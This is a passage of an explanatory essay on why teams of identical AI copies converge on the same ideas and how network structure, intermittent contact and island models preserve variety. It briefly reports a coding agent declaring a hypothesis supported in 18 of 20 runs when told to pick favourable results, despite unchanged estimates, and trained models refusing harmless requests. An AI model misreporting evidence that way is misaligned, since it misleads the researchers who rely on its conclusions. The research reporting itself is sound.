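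Assigned roles made a larger difference. Groups of junior researchers without a leader had a Vendi score of 8.1, while groups of experts from different fields had the lowest score, 4.7. DeepSeek-V3, which also judged the proposals, rated the experts' work slightly higher (8.5 out of 10, against 7.9). Assigning copies to different specialities to get more varied proposals could therefore produce less varied ones.

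Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute the loss of variety mainly to how agents interact rather than to the underlying model, but some of their results suggest that the model also matters a great deal. GPT-5.1 agents tended to stay within the same narrow range of ideas under all the roles and communication patterns tested. Models with stronger alignment training, which adjusts a model's answers to what people prefer, also produced less varied proposals when working alone. Copies of one model may therefore have little variety even before they interact.

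### Twenty analysts with the same weights

Copies can still differ considerably in how they carry out a given task. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5) each did the whole analysis 20 times, with no communication between runs. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the agents with 20 teams chosen at random from the 73 teams of human researchers that had already analysed the same data.

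They recorded which of 174 possible choices each statistical model used, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration. For any two models, they then calculated the share of the choices used in either that were used in both. The median overlap was about 0.45 among the human teams' models and about the same among Claude Code's. Codex's models were much more alike, with a median of 0.70.

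The figure for Claude Code does not prove that its runs took different approaches. Each run tried about 53 statistical models on average, while the human teams tried about 17. If every run had tried the same 53, two models picked at random would still usually have differed. Some direct evidence does show differences between runs, since 70% of Claude Code's runs used logistic regression and 30% never did. Codex's runs were more uniform on this choice. None used logistic regression, and 95% used ordinary least squares, the most common kind of regression.

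Both agents also chose from a narrower range of countries than people did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's did. Nearly all the runs would therefore have missed a pattern found only in Eastern Europe, and more runs of the same kind would probably have missed it too.

A shared instruction can also push nearly all the copies towards the same conclusion. In another condition, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Codex did so in 5, up from 3. Runs with varied methods can thus agree because of a shared instruction rather than the evidence.

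### Research teams with a shared forum

The 20 analysts worked alone, so their variety is what a group would have before sharing anything. In Anthropic's automated research projects, the groups did share. Wen and colleagues' undirected copies settled on a few methods, including self-training, in which a model learns from labels it has produced itself. But that study compared only one undirected team with one directed team, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

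In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of their study described earlier, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a similar comparison from a later project with more teams. Each of the 21 teams had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to make a small model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safety training. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea for all five copies to share, and seven received five different ideas, one per copy.

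Chen, Wen and Kirchner sorted the resulting methods into eight families and tracked how evenly the teams used them. Teams with five ideas began with variety equivalent to using about 3.7 families equally, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team, including those without human ideas, used the equivalent of about 1.3 families. Their scores did not differ clearly, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

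These teams converged about as thoroughly as the models predict for copies that share everything. Copies could get the code for every result from the forum, and a leaderboard ranked the methods by score, so a copy could easily build on the leader's work. In Lazer and Friedman's full network, too, different starting points soon stop mattering. However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not run matching teams without the forum, so the copies might have ended up in the same family of methods even without reading one another's results.

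All the copies in a team had also read the same survey of the published literature. On seven of the ten faults that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied, a single kind of training accounted for at least 88% of the proposed methods. People sometimes arrived at the same answer as the copies. For deception, the best of six ideas from human researchers and the copies' best method both relied mainly on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Copies of one model and unrelated people can evidently converge on an idea because earlier papers make it look promising.

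It is harder to tell whether the teams converged too early. Across the ten main runs, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, but gains usually slow in any search. The experiment with a novelty requirement gives better evidence. On sycophancy, copies that could test only unusual methods closed 34% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while copies free to choose any method closed 23%. The free team had therefore settled on one kind of method without finding a higher-scoring one. But there was only one run of each kind, and the unusual method did worse in the broader test of behaviour, so it may not have been better overall.

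In a week-long run, 12 copies worked on ten faults at once in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. The list of faults differed partly from the main study's and included misinformation, self-harm and harassment. The copies found their best acceptable solution 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions improved on it. Some submissions scored higher but failed other checks, mostly because the trained model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Even after those 80 hours, or roughly 960 hours of work across the 12 copies, nobody could tell whether the copies had reached the limit of what was possible or were stuck near a local optimum.

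Neither project found that sharing did harm. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran one team without a forum, and it scored lower than the team with one, but the gap was smaller than the differences that can occur between repeated runs. While developing their system, Wen and colleagues compared three ways to share findings. Putting every finding into each copy's workspace worked better than the two systems that the copies had to search. With full access, a copy could come across a useful result that it would not have known to look for. Wen and colleagues did not repeat this comparison at full scale, but it is evidence against the assumption that less complete sharing would have improved their results.

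### Proofs that split into parts

Teams of copies have succeeded most clearly on work that divides into parts that can each be checked reliably. In August 2026, Claude agents produced a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Agents working in parallel wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. According to Anthropic, the run took eleven days and produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

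The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. It keeps all the statements in one tree that records what each proof depends on, and it lets agents search for results they can reuse. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at the same university, reports that early attempts without this structure failed because agents lost track of the state of the work and repeated what others had done. The problem was poor coordination rather than premature convergence, and the remedy was to give every agent more information about the others' work.

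Sharing is less risky in a project like this because a proved statement does not compete with the other statements. When one agent proves a statement, the others can use it while they continue with their own parts. Lean also checks whether each proof is correct, so agents need not rely on each other's judgment. Software can offer similar advantages when it has many separate tests, as in the compiler project described earlier. Its 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for $20,000, according to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

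The Fermat team also had little need to explore overall proof strategies. Its plan closely followed the proof Andrew Wiles published in the 1990s, so the route was already known to work. A team looking for the first proof of an open problem has to choose among routes that may all fail. If every copy rates the same route most promising, a tree of statements could help them work through it efficiently without prompting any of them to try another.

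## How can a group share results and still keep its variety?

A developer who wants copies to try different approaches can limit whose results each copy sees, or when it sees them. Both limits slow the spread of the leading solution without stopping it. But they mainly protect existing differences, and copies of one model start with few, so the developer also has to create differences.

### Small groups with a few links between them

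In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) removed the organizational code from March's model and let members learn directly from one another. Each member has six contacts, most of them in the member's own group of seven, and holds beliefs about 100 questions. In every period, members have a 0.3 probability, on each question, of adopting the majority view among their contacts who score higher than they do.

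The problem is harder than March's because the questions are scored in 20 blocks of five, and a block earns five points only if all five answers are right. Four right answers earn nothing, much as activities A and B were worthless without C.

Fang and colleagues redirected some links at random to members of other groups and ran each setting 100 times. The organization's final score was highest when about 10% of links crossed between groups, or roughly four links to outsiders for each group of seven. As the share rose from 10% to 100%, members learned faster but finished with lower scores. When every member was linked to every other, the average final score was about 37 out of 100.

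Variety lasted longest when the groups were almost isolated, but the organization did worse than when 10% of links ran between groups, because good beliefs could not spread. Completely isolated groups scored close to zero, largely because of the scoring rule. If each belief is equally likely to start right, wrong or blank, a member has a 1 in 243 chance of starting with a given block right. In about 56% of isolated groups, no member starts with a complete block. All seven members then score zero, so none has a better contact to learn from, and their beliefs never change. Isolation would do less damage to members who could test ideas for themselves, as AI copies can.

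The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), reports that moderate linking remained best across wide ranges of problem complexity, staff turnover and change in the environment.

Semi-isolation slows learning, since a good belief may take many periods to reach distant groups. It also protects only existing variety. Fang and colleagues point out that an organization in their basic model cannot regain diversity once it has lost it. In their model, as in March's, members who all started with the same beliefs would learn nothing.

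### Contact at intervals

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, kept the groups fixed and varied how often people saw each other's work. Groups of three had 17 rounds to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, and each person submitted a route every round. Some people saw their partners' latest routes every round, some every third round, and some never.

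| | Contact every round | Contact every third round | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rounds in which a person was close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Chance of improving from there | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route significantly more often than groups with constant contact, after Bernstein and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the map and the participants' ability. They also found it more often than groups with no contact, but that difference could be due to chance. The average quality of all routes was about the same with occasional and constant contact, and worse with no contact. Occasional contact therefore did about as well as the better of the two alternatives on each measure.

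The last two rows of the table suggest why. "Close" means that 22 or 23 of the 25 legs were right and nobody in the group had yet found the shortest route. People in constant contact were often close but rarely improved from there. Multiplying the two rows gives the share of rounds in which people improved from a close position, which was about 0.9% with occasional contact, 0.5% with constant contact and 0.6% with none.

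Even the person with the best route in a group improved most in rounds of contact that followed time apart. This person had no better route to copy, but the partners' worse routes contained correct legs that the best route lacked. The partners' routes differed more after time apart, so they contained more of these legs.

The benefit therefore depends on people taking parts of each other's solutions. In Wu's simulations, agents that copied their best contact's whole solution every fifth round still did much worse in dense networks. A forum that opens once a day would probably protect little variety if every copy of the model then replaced its own code with the leader's.

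In a second set of trials, Bernstein and colleagues let participants reload their own best route with one click. People then tried fewer different routes, and they found the shortest one about equally often in all three arrangements, in 38% to 39% of trials. Copies that keep their best code in a file can return to it just as easily, so they may need an explicit instruction to make fresh attempts while they are apart.

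Occasional contact did these groups little harm, since members waited at most two extra rounds to see each other's good routes. It also created some variety, because partners' routes became less alike during each period apart. Copies would diverge in the same way only if their random sampling or early results led them to try different solutions.

### Programs that evolve on islands

Computer scientists have combined both kinds of limit for decades in evolutionary search, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered versions of the good ones and discards the poor ones. In a single population, the descendants of an early leader can crowd out everything else. An island model prevents this by dividing the population into separate groups, called islands, that evolve independently. Every so often, the program copies a few good solutions to another island, a step called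 migration. Some systems also reset an island that has stopped improving.

*EvoMaestro* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a language model to write altered versions of programs. The model can edit one program (mutation) or combine ideas from two or more (crossover).

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Nature* in 2024, was an early system of this kind. It stores programs on islands, shows the model high-scoring ones, asks it for a new program and scores the result automatically. It found new constructions in combinatorics and a new rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. In 2025, the company's AlphaEvolve extended the method to whole codebases, open mathematical problems and the optimization of computing systems.

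In systems like these, each request in effect goes to a fresh copy that receives only its prompt. If the prompt contains programs from only one island, the copy can't imitate another island's best program. The designer can therefore keep copies separate by choosing which programs each one receives.

More recent systems give the copies longer memories. In *AgenticEvolve*, by Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), each island has its own agent, which runs it throughout the search, carries out experiments and remembers what it has tried. The three islands form a ring, and each agent periodically receives a list of its neighbours' best programs and decides whether to use any. This is close to a research team of copies with limited sharing, but all the islands start from the same program. Peng and colleagues found that letting agents experiment produced better programs, but both versions they compared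 had islands, so the comparison doesn't show whether the islands helped.

Migration can pass on information about a solution's design instead of copying the finished solution. *Evo-B&B* (2026) describes a system that does this with solutions that score well and behave differently from those on the receiving island. The model can use the information when it writes the next candidate. Sharing designs in this way reduces the risk that one program will take over every island.

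### What happens without the islands?

The most direct test of migration comes from *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), which used one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to fit 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. It compared islands linked in a ring, islands all linked to one another and islands with no migration. Only the ring beat the score Google DeepMind reported for AlphaEvolve. Linking all the islands to one another was only slightly better on average than no migration.

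Fang and colleagues' simulations would predict this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. Two of three runs of the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score by less than 0.06%, and the third fell 0.16% short. With differences this small, whether a setting passes that score may depend on luck. The system also never lets an island's best program migrate, so even the fully linked version shared less than a forum with a leaderboard does.

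Li and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs*, tested islands on 29 datasets. Their system writes small programs that turn raw data into more useful inputs for a prediction model. Each of its five islands specializes in one family of methods, such as ratios or trends over time. Replacing the islands with a single population hurt performance more than any other change they tried. Islands without assigned specialities did better than the single population, so separation seems to have helped by itself. Specialized islands that never exchanged anything did better than both.

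Exchange also worked better when it began after an island had stopped improving than when it followed a fixed schedule. Having the model combine programs from two islands worked better than copying a program from one island to the other. Both findings agree with the earlier simulations of late copying and partial copying.

*A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) also supports this. Without islands, the search made no progress between iterations 110 and 270 and finished with a score of 0.7287. Removing error feedback lowered the score less, to 0.7782.

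Other tests point the other way:

- *GigaEvo* (2025) reports no clear benefit from several islands, contrary to its developers' expectations.
- In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026), results improved as the system more often combined algorithms from different islands. The highest rate tested, 50%, was the best.
- *AdaEvolve* (2026) compared two islands with five. Two did better at packing circles, with a score of 2.619 against 2.589. Five did better on a signal-processing task, though results there varied so much that the difference could be chance.

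The second result conflicts less with *CodeEvolve* than it seems to, because combining two algorithms makes a new one. In Campbell and colleagues' simulations, fast networks did well when agents copied only part of a solution. The *AdaEvolve* result may reflect the main drawback of islands. If the total number of attempts is fixed, each extra island leaves fewer attempts for the others, and several islands may use their attempts to make the same discoveries.

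The choice of search method may also matter less than how people set up the problem. Gideoni and Risi (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that simple and complex methods did about equally well at improving mathematical bounds when they searched the same space of programs. Islands are easy to add to a large search and sometimes help, but these tests don't justify expecting a large gain from them on a new problem.

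### Giving copies different starts

Li and Ramakrishnan's specialized islands did better than unspecialized ones, it seems partly because each had a reason to search somewhere different. Several other systems create differences on purpose. In *CUCo* (2026), the model writes a different starting program for each island, under different instructions. *Evolving Towards Better Codes* (2026) describes a search for error-correcting codes that begins with eight islands, most of which receive a short prompt about a particular way to construct codes. One island builds codes from scratch and uses the current best only as a fallback, and another has no direct access to the standard toolkit. These two can find approaches that a search relying on the best existing code and the usual tools would miss.

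If the islands start alike, they repeat some of the same work. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that redundant starting programs waste expensive model calls and evaluations. Replacing some copies with new copies of the same model wouldn't solve this.

Different starts are also not enough without some separation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams five different ideas and a shared forum but did nothing to protect the extra variety this created, and the teams soon lost it. A ring of identical islands has the opposite weakness, since it separates the groups but gives them all the same start.

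Assigning starting approaches to copies wastes some effort, because some will be poor ones that no copy would have chosen. Assigning only broad directions, as Wen and colleagues did, limits this waste.

### A schedule for 100 copies

The simulations can help a developer decide how many teams to form. Suppose 100 copies work on a problem with 20 yes-or-no choices, each copy tests one random change per round, and teammates share everything. Suppose also that each climb has a 10% chance of ending on a very good peak, and that the teams' starting points are independent.

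| Teams | Copies per team | Chance that at least one team reaches a very good peak | Average rounds to find the only remaining improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 41% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 65% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 88% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1 | almost 100% | 20 |

Dividing the 100 copies into ten teams slows each climb by a factor of at most about two and a half, even though each team has only a tenth of the copies. The slowdown is this small because 100 copies on one climb mostly repeat each other's tests. The gain from dividing them depends on the teams starting from different places. If the ten teams followed only three different approaches, the chance of reaching a very good peak would be 27% instead of 65%.

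A project with time for 60 rounds, or 6,000 tests, could follow the schedule below. It is an untested illustration based on the models and experiments above.

| Rounds | Work | Sharing between teams |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | List about 30 approaches, merge those that use the same underlying method, and assign one broad approach to each of ten teams | Background facts and known failures |
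| 1–20 | Each team develops its own approach | Facts useful to everyone, such as a fault in the data, but no scores or code |
| 21–40 | The seven strongest teams continue, while the other three combine parts of different teams' work or start on unused approaches | Each team sees two other teams' results every fifth round |
| 41–60 | 80 copies improve the best solution, each working on an assigned part, and 20 continue with the strongest alternative | Everything |

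The first period lasts 20 rounds so that most teams can finish a climb. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations, climbs on moderately rugged landscapes took six or seven steps. A team of ten would need about 17 rounds on average to take seven steps, even if only one change would help at each step.

A developer could also end the separation when most teams have stopped improving, as Li and Ramakrishnan's system does for each island. Five rounds without progress is a reasonable signal that a team has stopped improving. If one improvement were still available, a team of ten would miss it for five rounds in a row only about 8% of the time. If results are noisy, the developer should wait longer, because a team may look weak due to bad luck.

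Sharing facts from the start avoids some duplicated work without drawing teams towards the leader. In the middle period, teams can borrow parts from each other while they still have different solutions. Full sharing comes last, when spreading the best solution quickly helps most and there is less variety left to lose. The 20 copies on the alternative are there in case the group chose the wrong leader.

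The main drawback is delay. Suppose that in round 5 one team finds the approach that will eventually win. The other 90 copies work without it until round 20, running 1,350 tests in that time, more than a fifth of the project's total. Those tests are wasted if the early leader was already the best approach available, so the delay is worthwhile only if another team might find something better.

A shorter project should use fewer teams. In ten rounds, a team of ten might complete four steps of a seven-step climb, while 100 copies working together would probably finish it. If a problem has a single peak, there is no reason to form separate teams.
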